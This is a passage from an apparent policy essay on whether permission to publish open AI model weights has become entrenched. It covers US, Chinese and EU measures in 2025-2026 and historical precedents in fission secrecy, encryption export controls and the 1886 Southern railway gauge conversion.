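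That May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with other countries, but it did not object to the exemption for published weights. In July 2025 its AI Action Plan called on the government to encourage open models, partly because they might become global standards, and left the decision to publish with developers. The previous administration had also left publication unrestricted, though the two disagreed about much of AI policy.

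Other officials were less relaxed about Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four attempts to discourage or block their use in 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply.
- Two security offices considered a public warning about the companies.
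- The White House considered an order that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules based on its powers to protect domestic supply chains.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. Axios' account doesn't mention pressure from companies that used the models, so this looks more like a policy preference than entrenchment. At least one influential official on that side, Sriram Krishnan, had left by July 2026.

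A fifth attempt got further, and again the obstacle wasn't American users. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), a panel of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but by June 2026 the administration was holding back to avoid friction with Beijing.

In the same month, the government acted against a closed developer within hours. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The officials needed no new law, but they relied on the company being able to switch its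 models off, which the publisher of an open model can't do.

### The ban talk of July 2026

Kimi K3 revived the idea of restricting Chinese models. Days after its launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot or Chinese companies generally of stealing American technology through distillation. They avoided attacking open weights themselves. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios defended distillation that makes smaller, cheaper models and condemned secret copying on an industrial scale. Bessent warned that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

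Senior officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. After an outcry from the technology industry, the officials turned to making American models more competitive.

This episode fits entrenchment better than the earlier ones, because American companies objected and officials then changed course. But officials had other reasons for caution. Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, was due to visit in September, and industry officials expected no hard measures before then. The British and American testing institutes had also just reported that K3's cyber capabilities were well below those of leading models, which weakened the security case for acting quickly.

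One of the threatened penalties, an Entity List designation, may also have changed little. Axios described it as effectively cutting off US access without a licence. But Z.ai was already on the list, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), when Nvidia republished Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Hugging Face used Nvidia's copy.

### The letter of 24 July and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They accepted that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they opposed prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed suppliers would be single points of failure. They asked the government for computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for shared datasets and testing tools, and urged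 it to avoid "premature restrictions". They also wanted it to treat unlawful extraction from closed models separately from ordinary distillation.

PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counted 77 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has about 270 names, so most signatories joined after PPC Land's count. Amazon is on the longer list but not among the early signatories that PPC Land named, so it probably joined later too. Amazon published Ergo about four months after the letter.

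OpenAI's signature was more surprising, because two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had grouped it with Anthropic in a dispute with open-model advocates. But signing required little from a company that mostly sells closed models, since the letter left room for action against unlawful copying and for restrictions that weren't "premature". OpenAI had also published open weights the year before.

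Some signatories had clearly built on open weights. DoorDash, a food delivery company, signed early, and the House committee later investigated its use of Chinese models. Together AI and other hosting companies also supported the letter, as did Unsloth, which repackages open models. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Qwen but isn't on either published list of names, so a company can depend on free weights without publicly defending them.

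Nvidia, whose chief executive became the public face of the campaign, has a different interest. It sells the chips that run open models, and cheap models help it sell more of them whether or not users already depend on an older model. Its support is therefore good evidence that the lobby is powerful but weak evidence that past releases created it.

Anthropic didn't sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning US businesses from using open-weight models would address neither of his main fears, because an authoritarian government could train a powerful model in secret and never publish it, and those likely to misuse a published model are seldom legitimate American companies.

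He proposed three other measures:

1. Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
2. Deter distillation on an industrial scale.
3. Require safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, but disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

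Critics doubted Anthropic's motives. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. An unnamed source told Axios that leading labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. This doesn't directly contradict Amodei, since the source didn't name Anthropic. The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, though such restrictions need not amount to a ban.

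Others found Anthropic inconsistent. In June, it had called the order against its own models disproportionate because similar capabilities were widely available elsewhere. The Next Web pointed out that defenders of open weights used the same reasoning in July. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya added that AI companies sued over training on pirated books are awkward opponents of distillation, and that a company that sells to the US military can object to certain states using AI but not to state use in general.

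These objections weaken Anthropic's credibility more than its proposals. Mandatory testing would protect closed companies if it cost open developers much more, which depends on details nobody had settled. Amodei also wrote that testing would work only if it were global and included even the Chinese Communist Party, which makes his third measure much harder to achieve than the first two.

### From bans to purchasing rules

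In August the White House completed a framework that lets developers submit closed models for government review before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the text explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release. Participation is voluntary, so the framework would have been a poor way to restrain Chinese companies in any case. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed to fear a closed oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

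Meanwhile, Congress worked on narrower measures. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) described two more proposals, neither of which had become law by mid-October.

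The first, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or buying software that relies on them. The second, a section of the Senate's annual defence bill, would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, or models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging.

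The wording on derivatives could affect much of the American open ecosystem, since many of its largest models are adapted from Chinese ones. A software company that built on one of them could still sell to banks and shops but not to the Pentagon, which gives it a reason to change its base model or lobby against the section.

Private measures may also have reduced the pressure for a rule. In October, Anthropic reported that new defences had cut by 90 to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. Zhou notes that Sacks saw such defences as a reason for the government to hold off.

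By November the administration was considering a disclosure rule, a much milder measure than a ban. According to a Reuters story, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), companies such as Airbnb would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage the practice without angering industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the plan had much support.

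Two days later, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published their investigation. They compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think the response came far too late, given the early warning. The comparison is only partly convincing, because they also estimate that replacing a model can take months and say that removing the equipment took years. Their argument that models are hard to trace is more convincing, because a company can adapt and rename a model and pass it on inside other products without disclosing its origin.

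The US Republicans mainly asked for support rather than prohibition. They urged President Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing power and to have government agencies use the developers' products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. If he agreed, more American companies would have a stake in open release.

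The administration was still willing to impose tough controls elsewhere, so its restraint over weights didn't reflect a general reluctance to confront China. In mid-November it issued rules against remote use of advanced American chips and servers, which ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes as a way to block China's indirect access.

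### China's draft controls

China's government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, but so far it hasn't. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi called for encouraging "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance development and security, though some observers took the speech as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster noted that the phrase "open source and openness" dates from a 2017 national AI plan, before large language models existed, and that Xi's next point was about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese regulation of generative AI also gives development and security equal emphasis.

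Open release currently serves several Chinese interests. It attracts investors and staff to start-ups, brings business to Chinese cloud companies, and undercuts expensive American rivals. It also suits companies that have too few chips to serve every customer themselves. *Two Loops*, from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, adds that using AI widely in factories and robots could produce data that improves Chinese models further.

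The House chairmen describe a more deliberate plan, quoting researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". But developers abandoned Mistral and then Llama fairly quickly, so they may also leave Chinese models more readily than these researchers hope.

Webster doubted that Beijing would close its models out of fear of dissidents, because it already monitors the Chinese internet so thoroughly. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were a more plausible trigger. In July, the same month that Xi praised openness, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

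On 16 October, two Chinese ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies banned or restricted from export. The draft adds 40 technologies. Of these, 23 concern AI, including core language-model technology, AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, and the automatic generation of malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the outright ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

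For most other models, the controls would depend on how a company supplies them abroad. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) gives the commerce ministry's explanation. The table compares the proposal with the two American measures.

| Way of supplying a model abroad | US rule, January 2025 (rescinded) | US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
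|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | Exempt | Not relevant, since both models were closed | Exempt if already public; other open-source exports could get easier or automatic licences |
| Selling access by API or app | Not covered | Licence needed | Exempt |
| Installing the model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed for the most advanced closed models, with exceptions | Licence needed | Open to restriction if it transfers restricted technology |

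Under the draft, China could restrict Alibaba from installing an unpublished Qwen model in a foreign bank's own data centre, but the controls wouldn't apply if the bank used the same model through Alibaba's API. The draft therefore favours closed, hosted access, which keeps the weights under Chinese control, over private transfers of weights. In June, by contrast, US officials had treated hosted access itself as an export.

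The rules for new open releases are less clear. The exemption covers technology that is already public, so it protects Qwen's existing weights. An unpublished model might need a licence, even if the ministry granted one automatically. Beijing could later tighten an automatic licence without writing a new law, and it would learn from the paperwork what companies planned to release.

Exporters had to start registering transfers of the listed technologies on the day the draft came out, before any final rule. The draft didn't stop open releases, as Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The public consultation closed on 15 November. It is unclear whether the ministries have changed the text since, or when a final catalogue will take effect.

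### What European law allows

The EU set its rules for open models in a statute, the AI Act of 2024. Developers of general-purpose models must normally give technical documentation to regulators on request and to companies that build on the models. Developers are exempt from this requirement if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

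The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. A common estimate of training computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × tokens of training text

The EU treats open models leniently if their training took less than 10²⁵ operations, but puts those above that threshold under much the same duties as closed models. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a third of the threshold. A model that used 100 billion weights for each token and was trained on 20 trillion tokens would exceed it.

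The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, whose open-source exemptions PPC Land mentions, also define "open" narrowly. A licence doesn't count as open if it limits use above a certain number of users or requires some businesses to buy a separate commercial licence. The Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open licences have such requirements, so those models probably don't qualify for the exemptions.

The negotiations over the Act show how an open developer can gain allies early. In November 2023, late in the talks, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the models underlying AI products. Mistral, a seven-month-old French company that had published its first open model that September, lobbied for the same result. The three governments didn't get everything they wanted, since the final law includes duties for general-purpose models. They were acting more to protect European companies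 they hoped would grow than to protect any large group of existing users.

The exemption is now harder to remove than an American policy statement, because repealing it would require a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member governments. But the Commission can adjust the threshold for systemic risk by itself unless Parliament or the governments object. Lowering the threshold would remove the exemption from many more open models without changing the law's text on openness.

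### Sovereignty as a source of support

Many governments want "AI sovereignty", the ability to run and adapt AI without permission from a foreign company or state. Anthropic's June shutdown showed them why it might matter. Foreign customers lost Fable 5 because of a decision in Washington. A ministry running downloaded weights on its own machines would not have been affected. Several national projects had already built on Llama.

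These governments have a strong reason to support open weights but limited power to protect them. Officials in Washington and Beijing decide what most of the leading developers may publish, and these governments have no say in those decisions. They can best protect open weights by publishing models themselves, as most of the government-backed projects do, though those models are generally not the strongest available.

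Politicians also use sovereignty to argue for restrictions. The July letter said that open weights would advance American sovereignty, while the House chairmen warned that a company using a Chinese model also brings in the priorities of developers who increasingly answer to Beijing. A government can welcome open weights and still exclude those from a rival country.

### Entrenched, or only unchanged?

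The best argument that permission to release open models has become entrenched begins with the growth in opposition to restrictions. In 2025 a few officials privately stopped proposed restrictions. In July 2026, with Chinese models in much wider use, 77 organisations opposed restrictions within days of the first reports, and nearly 200 more joined them. The proposals then shrank from sanctions to purchasing rules and a website notice. Chinese officials, who face no such lobby, also chose to exempt what is already public. If Washington now subsidises American open models, more companies will have a stake in keeping publication legal.

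The strongest argument for the opposite view is how quickly other AI rules changed. The January 2025 export rule lasted four months. President Trump abolished a safety review for new models and brought one back 17 months later. The order to Anthropic took effect almost at once, and China required exporters to register on the day it published a draft. The United States allows Chinese open models mainly because officials have chosen not to use powers they already have, so opponents have no protective law to repeal.

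A serious attack could change that choice quickly. The House chairmen cite public reports that in the autumn of 2026 an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A similar attack on American banks would give supporters of a ban visible victims at home, which they have lacked.

The second view fits the evidence better for Chinese models in the United States. Their protection in 2026 depended partly on diplomacy with Xi and could weaken if relations worsen. American and European developers' freedom to publish looks more durable, but nobody has tested it properly, because almost all the reported US proposals targeted Chinese companies.

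Amodei's third measure, a rule that American developers must pass safety tests before publishing powerful weights, would be a better test of entrenchment. It wouldn't offend Beijing, so diplomacy couldn't explain its defeat. If Congress took it up after a serious incident and companies that had built on open weights still blocked it, the case that open release is entrenched would be much stronger.

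## Have earlier technologies been brought back under control after they spread?

People have already downloaded open models millions of times, and any new rule would come after that. Other groups have tried to regain control of something that had begun to spread. American physicists kept important findings about nuclear fission out of print in 1940, a year after a first attempt had failed. The US government restricted strong encryption in the 1990s and largely gave up in 2000. Railways in the American South abandoned an incompatible track width in two days in 1886. Nobody in these cases took back information that others already had. The physicists held back later findings, and the railways altered equipment they owned.

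### Szilard's first attempt at secrecy

Splitting a uranium nucleus with a neutron releases energy. If the split also releases enough new neutrons, they can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart traces the idea of keeping such research secret to the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. In 1935 Szilard suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and disliked the secrecy.

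Szilard was living in New York when he learned of the discovery of fission in January 1939. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a research group in Paris. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. Weart describes a more tentative letter, in which Szilard wrote that physicists should perhaps prevent publication and that a cable might follow. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

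Only one other group, which included Fermi and Szilard at Columbia, was then doing a similar experiment. It had reached the same result by mid-March and sent its papers to the *Physical Review*. Fermi believed scientists had a duty to publish, but he agreed to accept a majority decision, and the group asked the journal to delay publication.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate.

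Joliot refused, apparently because of the publication of a single letter, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account from 1945. Weart found several more reasons in the Paris group's recollections. The group thought a bomb was many years away and that German and Soviet physicists would learn the results anyway. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact when, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting it. If a rival published first, they could also lose the credit, and with it funding for nuclear power research.

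The plan was conceivable because so few laboratories were involved, but that also meant a single refusal could defeat it. Columbia released its papers. On 22 April Joliot's group published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

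### How American journals came to withhold papers

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Americans kept publishing, although Szilard withheld his paper on a reactor made of uranium and carbon. The editor of the *Physical Review*, John Tate (1940), confirmed on 14 February that the journal would hold it until Szilard agreed to its release. In April, at a meeting of the government's uranium committee, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves, but the government did nothing.

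That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually persuaded him to agree. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's absorption and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. It would have corrected the German error, but nobody can know whether Germany would then have built a reactor, let alone a bomb.

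Informal requests still didn't keep every sensitive paper out of print. In late May Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of that process without seeing its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

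Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a more reliable system. He chaired a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, and asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee let harmless papers through and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. It expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the system covered all American fission research. According to APS News (2024), the *Physical Review* received two papers in January and March 1941 on the discovery of plutonium but published them only after the war.

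Breit had advantages that Szilard lacked. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office, so a few editors could hold papers back without needing a promise from every laboratory. Authors could keep their claim to a discovery. The Paris group could no longer undo the agreement by publishing, because France was at war and close to defeat. The danger was also much more believable. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

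### PGP and the Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each bit added to a key doubles the work of guessing it. For decades the United States treated encryption products as munitions, and companies needed a licence to export them. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes a 1992 deal that made approval easier for some products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer could break such a key in about a month. The rules weakened encryption inside the United States too, because companies with large foreign sales often didn't want to make two versions of a product.

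In June 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann (2021) gave a couple of friends a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) to distribute, and it was on the internet the next day. PGP encrypted email with far longer keys than the export rules allowed. By September 1992 volunteers had helped him produce an improved version in ten languages. Prosecutors investigated whether he had broken export law, then dropped the case in early 1996. Zimmermann thinks the investigation made PGP more popular. MIT Press printed its code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government didn't challenge the book.

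In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would put strong encryption in telephones but let the government decrypt calls. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release the halves to investigators with legal authority. Buyers could choose other products, but officials hoped large government orders would make Clipper the usual choice.

Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, report that only two of 320 public comments were positive. The government still adopted the technology as a federal standard in February 1994. A few months later Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that users could bypass the government's access while keeping the encryption. Few customers wanted the chip.

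Kehl and her colleagues worked for an institute that campaigns for strong encryption, and Whitfield Diffie had testified to Congress against Clipper, so both histories come from the winning side. But the government's own actions confirm that it retreated. It allowed exports with 56-bit keys in 1998, then announced on 16 September 1999 that it would remove most limits based on key length. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that the Commerce Department loosened the draft rules further after companies and privacy groups criticised them, and issued the final version in January 2000.

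According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), companies still had to submit encryption products for technical review and needed a licence for many sales to foreign governments. The bureau processed 1,094 licence applications in the 2000 fiscal year, approved 842 and refused nine. It acknowledged that it could enforce controls on proprietary encryption more easily than on open-source encryption.

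### Did spread, commerce or the courts end the controls?

The spread of encryption made the main controls harder to justify, but it can't fully explain why they ended, because they lasted more than eight years after PGP appeared. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned for looser rules, paid for part of the survey.

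The courts added pressure but never finally settled whether the export rules were constitutional. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in February 1995 for the right to publish encryption code without a licence. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the text programmers write, counts as speech under the First Amendment. In May 1999 an appeals court ruled the export rules unconstitutional. Judge Fletcher wrote that they forced people to get permission before publishing and gave officials "boundless discretion".

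The government asked a larger panel of judges to rehear the case, and the court withdrew its opinion. Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the appeals court sent the case back to the original judge in April 2000, after the government had relaxed the rules. Bernstein continued his challenge, but in 2003 the judge ruled that he didn't have standing to sue. Relaxing the rules had helped the government avoid a Supreme Court ruling that might have permanently limited its powers.

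Commerce was probably the strongest force. As people began to shop and bank online, ordinary businesses needed encryption, and American software companies feared losing those customers to foreign rivals. A 1998 study projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. By the time the White House changed course, a bill to relax the rules had passed five committees and had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House of Representatives. Diffie and Landau point out that the White House kept more control by changing the regulations itself than it would have under a new law. They add that the government wanted to buy commercial products with good security, but its own rules discouraged companies from making them.

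The appeals court ruled only four months before the announcement, so the lawsuit may also have affected the timing. Most plausibly, companies had the political power to change the rules, while foreign products and the risk of a final defeat in court gave officials less reason to resist.

Diffie and Landau still judge that the controls succeeded for forty of their fifty years. Determined people could get strong encryption after 1991, but the rules kept it out of many common products, which mattered more to agencies that monitored large volumes of messages. Once the rules had gone, they were hard to bring back. A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, found no support and dropped the idea. But there was no evidence that encryption had helped the attackers avoid detection, so the episode doesn't show what would follow an attack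 that clearly depended on it.

The weak encryption also remained in some software after the rules that had produced it ended. Engineers mostly stopped using export-grade keys after 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make some browsers and websites use them. By then, the keys took only hours to break.

### Moving 13,000 miles of track

In the early 1880s the rails on most American track were 4 feet 8.5 inches apart, but on about three-quarters of Southern track they were 5 feet apart. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes how workers lifted each wagon with a steam hoist where the two widths met and swapped its wheel assemblies for ones that fit the other track. The wagons then had to travel more slowly and could tip over on bends.

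A railway that converted alone might gain little, because a line on the edge of the region would only move the break in gauge to its other end, and a line in the interior would cut itself off from its neighbours. Two major lines between the Midwest and the South still converted by themselves, in 1881 and 1885, which put pressure on competitors and showed them how to do the work.

Most of the remaining track belonged to members of the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, a cartel that had fixed freight prices since 1875. At its July 1885 convention, the member railways decided to convert the following year. In February 1886 they committed to converting on 31 May and 1 June. They chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, which matched the Pennsylvania Railroad, an important connection, and was close enough to the standard gauge for trains to run on both.

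The railways tested their methods before the main conversion. *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886 Part 3*, an engineer's account in Scientific American Supplement, reports that one railway converted about 200 miles of track one week early and brought in staff from its other divisions to learn. Crews had 24 to 26 men, and each crew was responsible for a section of track. On the main days, work generally began at 3:30 in the morning, and the men earned $1.50 whether they finished early or late. Some railways offered prizes for speed, but their crews tended to put in too few spikes, which made the track less safe. Freight traffic stopped for about three days across the South.

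The crews converted 13,000 miles of track in 36 hours. The share of Southern track compatible with the standard rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887. The work cost at least $1.2 million, or about $92 a mile, by Gross's estimate. One railway spent roughly 1.6 times the annual cost of its breaks in gauge, so it could have recovered the money in about 19 months.

The cartel gave the railways a place to agree on a conversion date, and it already had practice settling disputes and enforcing agreements. It could also keep prices up, so its members could expect to keep the savings. After the conversion, customers got better rail service, but freight prices barely changed, at least at first. On the shortest route that Gross studied, rail traffic rose by about 50% and steamship traffic fell by about 30%, but he found no effect on total shipments. Gross thinks the conversion might not have happened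 at that time or scale without either the cartel or mergers between railways. He can't prove this, since the two earlier conversions show that some lines were willing to act alone.

### How closely do these cases resemble published weights?

These three cases are well documented and had striking results, while many failed or forgotten attempts at control left fewer records, so the three are not a representative sample. They can suggest what to look for in AI policy, but they can't show how often control succeeds or which condition matters most. The physicists, for example, had few laboratories to deal with and were also working during a war, so their case doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

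| | Fission research | Encryption | Southern railways | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Two groups doing the key experiment in early 1939 | 512 foreign companies making or selling products by 1999 | One cartel with most of the region's track | Few leading developers, but a very large number of people with copies |
| Ease of copying | Easy once printed, but hard to discover independently | Very easy | Not relevant, since owners had to move physical rails | Easy to copy, but expensive to train from scratch |
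| Coordinator | Breit's committee and the journal editors | The US government, with no power over foreign makers | The cartel | None with authority over every major developer |
| Value of the alternative | Delayed credit, and protection from a wartime enemy | Low for users, who wanted strong encryption | High for the railways | High for developers that can sell access, low for users who need their own copy |

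Fission research resembles AI before a model is released. Only a few companies can train a leading model, much as only two groups were ready to detect the neutrons from fission. Joliot's fear that others would publish anyway resembles the argument that withholding a model achieves nothing when a rival will soon release a similar one. Breit's answer was to let scientists delay publication without losing credit for their discoveries. AI developers would need a different reward, because they publish weights to win customers and influence as well as credit.

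Hugging Face has less control over publication than the *Physical Review* had, because a developer that it turned away could post its weights elsewhere. The physicists on both sides of the Atlantic also had a common enemy, while the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which are rivals. Finally, a physics paper was only one step towards a bomb, whereas published weights are a finished product that people can use the same day on rented machines.

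The railway conversion is more like a group of companies agreeing to change the models they use. Hosting services and large customers could move to a new standard on an agreed date if each would gain from switching when the others did. A shared plan might have helped typists leave QWERTY in a similar way, if a better keyboard had been worth the trouble. But the old gauge disappeared from the lines when the railways moved their rails, while copies of an abandoned model would remain. The railways also wanted the change, whereas many businesses that use open models would lose from a restriction. And the railways coordinated through the kind of cartel that Congress banned in 1890.

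Encryption is the closest precedent for published model weights because anyone could copy PGP and no government could recall it. The encryption rules of the 1990s still influenced what large companies sold. A restriction on open models might similarly keep them out of banks and popular software while hobbyists and criminals continued to use them. That would help if the main danger came from mass-market products, but much less if it came from a few determined attackers.

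Strong encryption was also much easier to reproduce than a leading AI model, because programmers in many countries could write a new encryption program from published mathematics. A government therefore has a better chance of delaying the next powerful open model than the United States had of stopping the next encryption program, if the developer is within its reach.

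## When does a governance window close?

Each intervention has its own governance window, the period before change becomes too difficult or expensive, so one model can have several windows. Once Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it was too late to require safety tests before the model's release. Governments could still restrict the companies that host it, and hospitals could still prepare for attacks that use it. A warning that "the window is closing" is therefore hard to judge unless readers know which intervention it refers to, what event would make that intervention useless, and how much difficulty or expense would be too much.

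### Acting too early or too late

People know least about a technology's effects when it is easiest to change. David Collingridge (1980) called this the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology*. In 1908, for example, governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could predict the air pollution that cars would cause. By the time such harm is obvious, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

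According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology's effects become clear only as people deploy it widely and build it into the economy. Wide adoption therefore provides the evidence for a rule but also makes the rule harder to impose. Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can reverse or correct later, so that they keep some control even after a technology has spread. He didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem.

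Early knowledge about AI is also scarce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares two reports on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The US National Academies of Sciences looked mainly at specialised design tools and found that these tools couldn't produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. The research organisation RAND looked at general-purpose language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert-level performance in biology. Both organisations agreed that making a weapon still took substantial human expertise. Even so, a legislator might choose to monitor the risk after reading only the first report, but want to prevent it after reading only the second.

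*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that Collingridge's problem isn't a true dilemma. One reason to agree is that knowledge and control usually change by degrees, so there may be a middle period with enough of both. Publishing a model's weights doesn't fit this pattern well, because the developer loses control in a single day. But the developer can first keep the finished model on its own servers while evaluators test it, so knowledge can grow without any loss of control.

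### When politicians are paying attention

The political scientist John Kingdon described a different kind of window in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), one that opens when officials recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal, and the political mood favours action. Elections and budget deadlines open some windows on schedule, while disasters open others without warning. A window may close because officials think they have dealt with the problem, because they tried and failed, or because the news turned to other subjects. People who want a new rule therefore need a proposal ready before the window opens.

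American interest in restricting open models has faded and returned. On 5 August 2025, Michael Kratsios wrote that policymakers had been debating a ban "a year ago", according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). He was treating the debate as over, but the launch of Kimi K3 revived it less than a year later.

Political attention can return, but once a model is public, it stays public. The two kinds of window may also not be open at the same time. Before an attack, safety tests could still affect the model that attackers will use, but few politicians may care about requiring them. After the attack, politicians may be eager to require tests, but these can help only with later models.

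### The rising price of changing course

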